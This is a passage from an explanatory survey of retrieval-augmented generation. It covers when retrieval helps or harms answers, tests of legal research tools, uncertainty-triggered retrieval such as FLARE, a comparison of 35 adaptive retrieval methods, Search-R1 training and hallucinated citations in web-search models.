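
The Li Bai example fits the results of a larger experiment from the same period, reported in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA, a set of questions made from facts in the database Wikidata, and recorded how popular each question's subject was. Models did poorly on obscure subjects when answering from memory, and adding retrieval helped a great deal. On well-known subjects, retrieval sometimes did harm because a misleading passage turned a right answer into a wrong one.

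A hypothetical example shows how retrieving for every question can both help and hurt. Suppose a model with retrieval answers 70% of questions correctly on any subject. If it answers 20% correctly without retrieval on obscure subjects and 90% on famous ones, retrieval adds 50 points to the first group and takes 20 from the second. In real systems, accuracy with retrieval varies by subject, since search works better for some than for others. But a fixed system cannot avoid the loss, because it searches even when the model knows the answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore also studied deciding for each question whether to retrieve, which is the idea behind on-demand retrieval.

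### When the passages do not contain the answer

A retrieved passage can be on topic without helping to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. The answer does not have to be true, so a system can apply the test without knowing the right answer. Rashtchian and Juan, who co-wrote the paper, illustrate it with a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that explains how mistyped addresses cause 404 errors is relevant but insufficient.

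People judged 115 question-and-text pairs for the study, rating the retrieved text sufficient in 63 and insufficient in 52. The table shows four models' results in per cent.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

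All four models declined at least half the time when the answer was missing, but they also gave many wrong answers. They made errors even with sufficient text, so better search would not remove the problem entirely. The groups are so small that one answer changes a score by about two percentage points, and the ranking of the models could easily change in a larger test. All the models date from 2024.

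For larger tests, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the texts, after finding that it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Insufficient text was common, making up 55.4% of cases on Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

Retrieval also made models decline to answer less often. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is intended, since many of the refusals became correct answers. More worryingly, Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, which are probably harder.

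Declining whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models still got 35–62% of such questions right in the larger tests. Sometimes they could answer without the text or guessed a yes-or-no question correctly, and sometimes the text supplied one missing fact. Joren and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the risk of error from two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's estimate of its own confidence. The system declines when that risk is too high. This raised accuracy on the questions the models answered by up to 10%, although it made no difference for Gemma on Musique.

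Fine-tuning worked less well. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, after replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 chosen at random from those with insufficient text. After training, the model declined 2.2% of Musique questions, down from 11.8%, and answered 74.8% wrongly, up from 59.4%. One likely reason is that the other 1,600 examples kept their answers even where the text was insufficient, which taught the model to answer anyway.

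### A test of legal research tools

Commercial products face harder questions than these, yet LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three tools from these two companies, along with GPT-4 without retrieval. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running any. Some came from bar exams, some concerned law that varies by place or had recently changed, and 22 contained a false premise.

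Legal experts graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the question or gave no sources. In a sample of 48, a fourth grader who had not seen the original grades agreed with 85.4% of them. The table's last three rows give the causes the researchers identified, and one hallucination could have several.

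| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | Over a sixth | A third | Over a sixth |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving inapplicable law | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

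All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI did so partly because it answered less often, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so its collection often lacks the answer.

The errors occurred at different steps of the pipeline. A bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the underlying issue was negligence. A query rewriter might have caught this, but only by doing some legal analysis first. In another case, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion law that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022, and cited a real case that relied on it. This is the same problem as with the outdated profile of Starmer's government.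 Westlaw's tool more often found relevant material but misread it, and several times it reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

Such errors can be harder to notice than an invented case, because the link leads to a real document. A lawyer has to read the document to find out that it does not support the answer.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products have since changed. The 2024 tests refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem by then, but they are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use now.

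Later tests do not update the results of Magesh and colleagues. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialised tools, but the market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the legal tools 78–81%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

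A randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX also describes, comes closer to measuring the effect of retrieval in use. In it, 127 law students completed legal tasks. When they used Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool, their work contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. When they used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, their analysis was better but contained more hallucinations. The two tools differed in other ways too, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

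### What fixed retrieval requires and what it costs

Fixed retrieval searches every time, so it does not depend on the model's self-knowledge, its ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. It also does not change the answering model's weights, so a developer can correct a fact by replacing a document. This makes updates much simpler than with fine-tuning, but it does not show which method gives better answers.

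The drawback is that every question requires a search and more text to process, even a simple question about the capital of France. With ten passages of 128 tokens, a 20-token question becomes a prompt of 1,300 tokens. REPLUG processes slightly more, 1,480 tokens, because it repeats the question for each passage. Shi and colleagues argue that this adds no computation, since the model does not have to relate the passages to one another. That is reasonable for the passages, but the model must also process each token of the answer ten times instead of once, which matters for long answers.

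Newer models can read far more text, which has removed the limit that REPLUG was designed to get around, but additional passages can still do harm. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, found that longer contexts bring in more irrelevant text, which lowers the quality of answers. They propose splitting the retrieved text into parts instead of presenting it all at once. More text also may not contain more answers. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, the share of questions that could be answered from the text hardly changed.

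Some questions also need more than one search. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, give the example of a request for the specifications of the server used in "Project X". A single search may find documents about the project, but the system must learn the server's name from them before it can look up the specifications. Google's system for such requests breaks them into parts and keeps searching until it has sufficient context.

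## Retrieval triggered by uncertainty: FLARE and a test of 35 methods

On-demand retrieval can avoid the unnecessary searches and misleading passages that come with searching every time. But it needs a trigger, a rule for when to search, and a trigger is useful only if it can detect what the model does not know.

### How FLARE works

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method for long answers, where the need for a fact may arise halfway through. A summary of Joe Biden's life might need the name of a university and the date of a campaign announcement, and a single search for "Joe Biden" could miss both. FLARE therefore decides sentence by sentence whether to search.

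1. The system searches once with the user's question, and the model uses the results to write its first sentence.
2. For each later sentence, the model writes a draft without documents.
3. The system checks the probability of every token in the draft. If none is below a threshold θ, it keeps the draft.
4. If any token is below θ, the system turns the draft into a search query.
5. It puts the retrieved documents in front of the question and the answer so far, and the model writes the sentence again.
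6. It discards those documents and moves on to the next sentence.

Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", an example error from Jiang and colleagues. Biden attended the University of Delaware. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Joe | 0.98 |
| Biden | 0.99 |
| attended | 0.62 |
| the | 0.95 |
| University | 0.97 |
| of | 0.99 |
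| Pennsylvania | 0.35 |

Jiang and colleagues set θ to 0.8 for most of their tasks. At that threshold, the probabilities of "attended" and "Pennsylvania" are too low, so FLARE searches. The full draft would be a poor query because it would tend to retrieve pages about the wrong university, so FLARE removes every token with a probability below a second threshold, here 0.4, and searches for "Joe Biden attended the University of". In another version, a second language model writes a question about the doubtful phrase, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If the search finds a page with the correct university, Delaware, the model can correct the sentence.

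In this example, "attended" has a low probability because "went to" would have done just as well, while "Pennsylvania" has a low probability because the model has not learned which university is correct. FLARE searches in both cases. Searches triggered by wording alone are more likely in long sentences. If each token had an independent 2% chance of falling below the threshold because of style alone, a third of 20-token sentences would trigger a search. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) proposes separating the causes with two probes of the model's activations. One estimates how often the fact appeared in the pretraining text, and the other measures ambiguity or conflict. The system would search when the first probe indicates that the fact was rare.

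FLARE also misses confident errors. If the model had given every token in the false sentence a probability of 0.85, FLARE would have kept it. It also does not recheck a sentence after rewriting it. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard uncertainty measures can fail to rise when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer, so a second check might not help much.

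Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on three of their four tasks. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that combine two facts, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, and ASQA has ambiguous questions that need long answers.

| Set-up | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA |
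|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 |
| One search before the answer | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, most of the gain over a single search came from FLARE's choice of query. When the system searched before every sentence, it scored 39.0% using the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% using a draft of the next one. Removing low-confidence tokens from the draft raised the score to 51.0%. The uncertainty trigger mainly reduced the number of searches, because accuracy stopped rising once the system searched for about 60% of sentences. The trigger mattered more on StrategyQA, where accuracy fell when the system searched for more than half of the sentences.

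FLARE did not significantly improve results on two other datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of open-ended explanations. It also has to run the model again after each search. The main results come from at most 500 questions per task, and Jiang and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods.

### Letting the model or a classifier decide

Jiang and colleagues also tried prompting the model to write a search command whenever it needed to look something up. The model tended to write too few commands, so the researchers raised the probability of the bracket that opens one. This version scored only 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, which they attribute to the difficulty of teaching a model to write search queries through general instructions and examples.

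Self-RAG, by Asai and colleagues (2024), instead trains a model to decide when to search. The model learns to write special tokens among the words of its answer. One kind marks whether a search is needed at that point. After a search, other kinds grade whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model has written, and how useful the answer is. The system can use these grades to choose between candidate sentences. Because the training changes the model's weights, developers cannot apply it to a model they reach only through a company's interface.

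In Adaptive-RAG (Jeong and colleagues, 2024), a small separate model reads the question before the main model starts and chooses between no search, one search and a series of searches. *Fast or Better* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. A model can identify the author of *Romeo and Juliet* without searching. A model whose training text ends in 2022 needs one search to identify who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. To identify who was US president when the inventor of the telephone was born, a model may have to search first for Alexander Graham Bell's year of birth and then for the president in that year.

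Such a classifier needs training questions labelled with the right choice. Su and colleagues have the main model answer each question in all three ways and label it with the cheapest way that works. If the model is right both without a search and with one, the label is "no search". They drop questions that it gets wrong every time. A lucky guess also earns the label "no search", so they train a second, more cautious classifier, which always chooses at least one search. A setting α blends the weights of the two:

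W = (1 − α) · W_cheap + α · W_cautious

A user who cares mainly about cost sets α near 0, and one who cares mainly about accuracy sets it near 1.

A question's wording is a better guide to its complexity than to whether a particular model can answer it correctly. "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" is as simple as the same question about Albert Einstein, but a model is much less likely to answer the one about Kalai correctly.

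### The comparison of 35 methods

Papers on these systems often report how many searches a system saves but not how often it runs the language model, which can require more computation. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) measured both in a comparison of eight published systems with 27 general uncertainty measures on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

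The test of 35 methods used 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD usually need one fact, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue are multi-hop, meaning they need several. Every method searched the same copy of Wikipedia using BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

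All 27 uncertainty measures follow the same procedure. The model first answers without searching, and the measure scores how uncertain that answer is. A simple classifier, trained on other questions, then decides whether the score is high enough to justify a search. If it is, the system searches once and the model answers again.

Several of the measures use token entropy. At each step of the answer, the entropy is

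H = −Σ p · log p, summed over the possible next tokens

The entropy H is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the model answers "University of Pennsylvania". It gives the first token 0.97 and one alternative 0.03, so H is 0.13 (using natural logarithms). For "of", with 0.99 and 0.01, H is 0.06. For the last token, "Pennsylvania", the model splits its probability between four places at 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, so H is 1.34. Maximum entropy takes the highest of these values, 1.34. Mean entropy averages them to 0.51, which partly hides the model's uncertainty about the last token. Lexical similarity, another kind of measure, compares the wording of several sampled answers.

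The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average over all six sets. The last column gives the lowest and highest number of model calls per question on any set. The ideal trigger is a theoretical limit, a system that searches exactly when it needs to.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 32.8 | 1 |
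| Always retrieve | 49.6 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 1 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.0 | 2.1–5.1 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 39.7 | 2.7–4.4 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 40.3 | 1.5–5.2 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 4.1–6.3 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 37.8 | 9.9–14.6 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 49.4 | 65.6 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 53.4–80.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 1.2–2.0 |
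| Best uncertainty measure for each set | 51.2 | 66.2 | 38.4 | 39.9 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Ideal trigger | 60.8 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.4–1.9 |

IRCoT alternates between reasoning steps and searches until it reaches an answer. DRAGIN works like FLARE but ignores very common words when it looks for uncertain tokens. SeaKR monitors the model's internal states. Rowen compares answers in English and Chinese, and answers from different models, so its hybrid version makes more than 50 calls per question.

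On Natural Questions, the best uncertainty measure beat constant retrieval by 1.6 percentage points, or eight questions out of 500. This is weak evidence of better accuracy, because each score has a standard deviation of about two points and the researchers picked the best of 27 measures after seeing the results. The evidence for fewer searches is clearer, since lexical similarity matched the best score of 51.2% with only 0.58 searches per question. Its reported 1.6 model calls appear to count all the sampled answers as one call, so the true number would be higher. Maximum entropy can be computed from a single answer.

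On TriviaQA, where the model could already answer most questions, always retrieving scored 61.0%, compared with 63.6% for never retrieving. The gap was wider when answers had to match the reference exactly (52.2% against 59.2%). Using maximum entropy to decide when to retrieve scored 65.0% with 0.22 searches per question. The lower score from always retrieving fits the finding of Mallen and colleagues that retrieval can turn correct answers about well-known subjects into wrong ones.

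The more complex systems did better on multi-hop questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAGIN, IRCoT and Adaptive-RAG all scored about 45%, while the best uncertainty measure scored 38.4%. The complex systems can search again using what they learned from the first search. The simple procedure stops after one search, and a better trigger would not change that. With the leading uncertainty measures as triggers, it also searched for at least 90% of multi-hop questions, so it was barely selective.

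FLARE did worse in this test than in the paper that introduced it. It beat constant retrieval on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA but lost to it on the other four datasets. This may be partly because the test used short answers and FLARE was built for long ones. Llama 3.1 8B may also be a less suitable model for it.

### Good answers without self-knowledge

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested whether each method could identify the questions the model could answer without retrieval. Their main score, the AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen question the model can answer as more answerable than a randomly chosen one it cannot. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

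DRAGIN had the highest average accuracy of any real method in the table, but its AUC was only between 0.46 and 0.58 on the six sets. On TriviaQA, it treated essentially every question as unknown, although the model could answer 64% of them without help. Its accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from how it searches, with several rounds and carefully built queries, rather than from detecting when a search is needed.

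On Natural Questions, SeaKR had the highest self-knowledge AUC of the methods the researchers examined in detail, at 0.64, but the lowest accuracy, below even that of never retrieving. Its AUC also varied widely between datasets, at 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which is worse than guessing. Adaptive-RAG was close to chance on TriviaQA, at 0.49, but reached 0.71 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The AUCs of the five leading uncertainty measures varied less, from 0.57 to 0.74.

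Answer accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of a retrieval trigger. A system may search too often and still answer well because its searches return useful information, or it may correctly detect gaps in its knowledge and then fail to fill them.

The triggers also depended on the questions used to set them. When the researchers trained a classifier on one set of questions and applied it to another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but judgements of what the model knew often became much less reliable, and the systems tended to search more. A developer who sets a trigger using one kind of question may lose much of the expected reduction in searches when users ask another kind.

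### What a better trigger could add

The ideal trigger keeps the model's closed-book answer when it is right and searches otherwise. Comparing it with the two fixed policies shows how often retrieval helps and how often it harms. On Natural Questions, the model answered 44.6% correctly alone, and the ideal trigger raised this to 60.8%, so retrieval corrected 16.2% of the answers. Constant retrieval reached only 49.6%, which means that it also spoiled 11.2%:

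44.6 + 16.2 − 11.2 = 49.6

On TriviaQA, retrieval corrected 10.0% and spoiled 12.6%, which is why it did more harm than good.

A perfect trigger would avoid all the spoiled answers and score 11.2 points higher than constant retrieval on Natural Questions. The best uncertainty measure gained 1.6 points. No real trigger is likely to gain all 11.2, because some answers change by luck and the perfect trigger's score includes every lucky correct answer. Even with a perfect trigger, the model would answer 39.2% of the questions wrong, because it failed on them both with and without the documents. Those questions need better search or reading, or a model that declines to answer.

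The benefit is smaller when retrieval rarely makes answers worse. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a second test on 1,659 factual questions from users of a system built by MTS AI, which employs some of the researchers. Human annotators had rated each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for usefulness.

| Method | Average usefulness | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.442 | 0 |
| Mean entropy | 0.601 | 0.42 |
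| SAR, an entropy measure weighted by relevance | 0.728 | 0.91 |
| Always retrieve | 0.736 | 1 |
| Ideal trigger | 0.743 | 0.48 |

Here, retrieving every time was almost as useful as the ideal trigger, so a better trigger could save about half the searches but hardly improve the answers. The real uncertainty measures could not save many searches without making the answers less useful. Mean entropy did better than random selection, since searching on a random 42% of the questions would have given a usefulness of only about 0.565. But a company that cared more about its answers than its search costs would have done best to retrieve every time.

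The same research group later tried to decide whether to retrieve without first running the model. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 features drawn from outside the model, including the popularity of the people or things in the question. Individual groups of these features averaged 38.2–38.9% over the six sets, about the same as the 38.4% for constant retrieval. Deciding this way takes less computation, but it closes almost none of the gap to the ideal trigger's 47.1%.

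### Do the results hold for newer models?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter model and acknowledge that others might behave differently. A stronger model knows more, so it has less to gain from searching, and it may also be better at ignoring a bad passage. The exact accuracies and thresholds should therefore differ for other models. The link between token probabilities and errors has been found in at least one other family of models. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had lower closed-book accuracy when their answers had lower token probabilities.

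Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, ran a similar test with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. They drew 500 questions from each of the same six sets, but could not test entropy or FLARE because their interface did not supply usable token probabilities. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and searched if the confidence was below a threshold. Tuning on separate questions gave thresholds of 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 0.9 for Claude, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini skipped a search only when they gave a confidence of 1.

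The table shows averages across the three models. F1 measures the overlap between the words in the answer and the reference answer, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search at random, equally often | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Search when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
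| Ideal choice for each question | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

The models were badly overconfident. GPT-5.5's stated confidence averaged 0.85, but only 36% of its answers matched the reference exactly. Low confidence was still somewhat better than chance at predicting which questions would benefit from a search (AUC 0.63). Triggered retrieval fetched 20% fewer passages than constant retrieval but used 28% more tokens, because every question needed a preliminary answer.

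The gain in F1 over constant retrieval is less convincing. It was statistically significant in only two of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and in one other, constant retrieval was significantly better. One of the two was GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions, where the trigger raised F1 by 0.034 even though it searched for 98.8% of the questions. Skipping the search for the other 1.2% could have added at most 0.012, so most of that gain must have another cause, such as the different prompts or random variation.

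The absolute scores are also strange, because GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.26 on Natural Questions without retrieval, while the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B had 0.495 in the earlier experiment. Extra words lower F1, and the Llama prompt included example answers, so the difference is probably due more to the format of the answers than to what the models knew. Sah and colleagues also searched small document collections that they built for each question set, which is unlike searching the whole web.

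Some patterns from the Llama experiment did recur. Always retrieving lowered the scores of Gemini and Claude on TriviaQA, and a trigger recovered the loss. Gemini scored 0.756 without retrieval, 0.742 with constant retrieval and 0.765 when it searched for only 19% of the questions. Scores also remained far below those from an ideal choice of when to search. These results support using a trigger where a model already knows most of the answers, but they do not show that uncertainty reliably indicates when newer models need to search. Developers who can train a model can also use reinforcement learning to teach it when to search.

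## Models that run their own searches: Search-R1 and web search

Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write search queries while it works through a question. The model makes many attempts at a task, and an algorithm makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable. The trained model searches whenever it writes a search command, whereas FLARE starts a search when a token's probability falls below a threshold that its developers chose.

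### How Search-R1 works

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short instruction for the model to reason first, put any search query between two markers, and put its final answer between two others. Each attempt then runs in a loop.

1. The model writes until it reaches the end of a query or the end of an answer.
2. If it wrote a query, the system runs the search and inserts the best three passages into the text, between markers of their own.
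3. The model continues from the longer text and can search again.
4. The attempt ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Suppose a user asks which region the current British prime minister once led as mayor. A model trained on old text could search for the prime minister's name, find Andy Burnham in the results, search for Burnham's earlier posts, and answer "Greater Manchester". A system limited to one search would have to find both facts at once.

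The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Greater Manchester", the answer "the region around Manchester" scores 0. The model is not rewarded for good queries or penalized for useless ones, and "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

Jin and colleagues tested two algorithms for turning these rewards into changes to the weights. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. If two of five attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.4, so the correct attempts score 0.6 above average and the wrong ones 0.4 below. After some rescaling, these differences become the "advantage" of each attempt. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. PPO replaces the group average with a second network's prediction of the reward. Both algorithms make queries that led to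 correct answers more likely, without giving the model examples of good queries.

The inserted passages complicate this, because they are part of the text of the attempt but the model did not write them. Search-R1 leaves them out of the training objective, which in simplified form is

J = Σ I(t) · ρ(t) · A(t) / Σ I(t), summed over the tokens t of an attempt

A(t) is the advantage, and ρ(t) is the token's new probability divided by its old one. I(t) is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from a retrieved passage. The full version also limits how much the model can change in one step. If an attempt has 150 tokens from the model and 450 from Wikipedia, then without I(t), three-quarters of the terms in the sum would depend on how likely the model is to write the Wikipedia passages, which is unrelated to how well it searches. In the main experiment, average accuracy was 43.1% with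 this masking and 34.3% without it.

### Gains over fixed retrieval

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two datasets and five others. Every retrieval method used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia and the same retriever. The table shows the percentage of the larger model's answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

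| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 13.4 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Fixed retrieval | 34.9 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

The paper reports that the larger model improved by 41% over fixed retrieval and the smaller one by 20%, in relative terms. The larger model gained 12.7 percentage points (from 30.4% to 43.1%) and the smaller one gained 5.5 (from 27.0% to 32.5%).

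Part of the gain may come from training rather than searching. Search-R1 was trained on thousands of similar questions, while the model with fixed retrieval had no extra training. Training without a search engine also raised the average from 18.1% to 27.6%, perhaps partly because the model learned to give the short answers that exact matching requires. The comparison has no fixed-retrieval model trained in the same way, so it cannot separate the benefits of better searches and training. The best sign that repeated searching matters is the result on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, where fixed retrieval did little better than no retrieval and Search-R1 scored more than three times as high as fixed retrieval.

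Results also depend on how the model is trained. The same 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 35.0% when trained with GRPO instead of PPO. It learned faster with GRPO, but the reward eventually collapsed. The 3-billion-parameter model barely beat fixed retrieval on some multi-hop datasets when training started from the pretrained version. It did better when training started from a version already trained to follow instructions.

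Search-R1 does not fit neatly into the scheme of Li and colleagues, who order the classes by how much they change a model's parameters. It can change all the weights, as fine-tuning does, but it does so to teach the model how to search, and the facts still come from documents. The same is true of Self-RAG. Both belong with retrieval if the reader wants to know how a system stays up to date, but developers need access to the weights, as they do for fine-tuning.

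The training may also change which questions the model can answer unaided. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions a model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 of similar training to 24.3% at step 300. The model could have learned some answers from the rewards, or become better at recalling facts it already had.

### Web search and false citations

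Companies now sell models that choose their own web searches and are much stronger than those in the Search-R1 experiments. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on questions meant to stay difficult even with a search engine, because older tests had become too easy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1%, and about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong.

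HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools. After each answer, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

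A judge based on GPT-5-mini then extracts claims from the answers, searches for each cited source, and downloads its full text, including PDF files. It checks whether the reference exists with the details given and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. Programming answers seldom cite sources, so their rate is the share of whole answers that install, import or call something that does not exist.

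Fan and colleagues based their main results on 100 opening questions from each of the three cited subjects and all 200 on programming. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
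| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement came from research and medicine. The rate rose slightly for Opus on programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases, but with 600 programming answers and at most 1,500 legal claims per model, both increases could be due to chance. On legal cases, reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. The version without reasoning had a rate of 46.4%.

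The closed-book rates count a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so they do not mean that 60% of what Opus wrote was false. A model without search has to produce its citations from memory, so search helps in this test partly by letting the model find correct citations. A user who did not need sources might notice a smaller improvement.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured bad references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. Search reduced bad references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. As with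 the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, a reader who checked only that the source existed would miss the error.

One cause is that the models could often find a paper but could not open its PDF, so they filled in the details without reading it. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopedias, whose text is easier to open. The gap between the two models may therefore be due as much to their choice of sources as to how carefully they read.

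The automatic judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content checks, in a sample of about 120 claims from the research questions. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content checks. A judge with that error rate can detect a fall from 84% to 30%, but cannot rank models two or three points apart. The models date from late 2025, so the rates don't show how newer models perform.

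In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates also generally rose in later turns of a conversation, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. The model's earlier answers are part of its input, where an invented reference looks the same as a real one. In programming, hallucination rates fell in later turns, probably because the later questions were narrower.

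### Obscure facts and invented ones

A model that runs its own searches still has to recognise when it needs one. Fan and colleagues examined a related ability with 350 short questions, some about obscure things and some about things they had made up. The obscure things included research papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by little-known artists in local galleries. Questions about invented papers and artworks used the same templates, so they differed only in whether the item existed.

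Models tended to decline questions about invented items and to give wrong answers about obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented title leaves none. This fits Kalai and colleagues' result that tests encourage guessing when they give no credit for declining.

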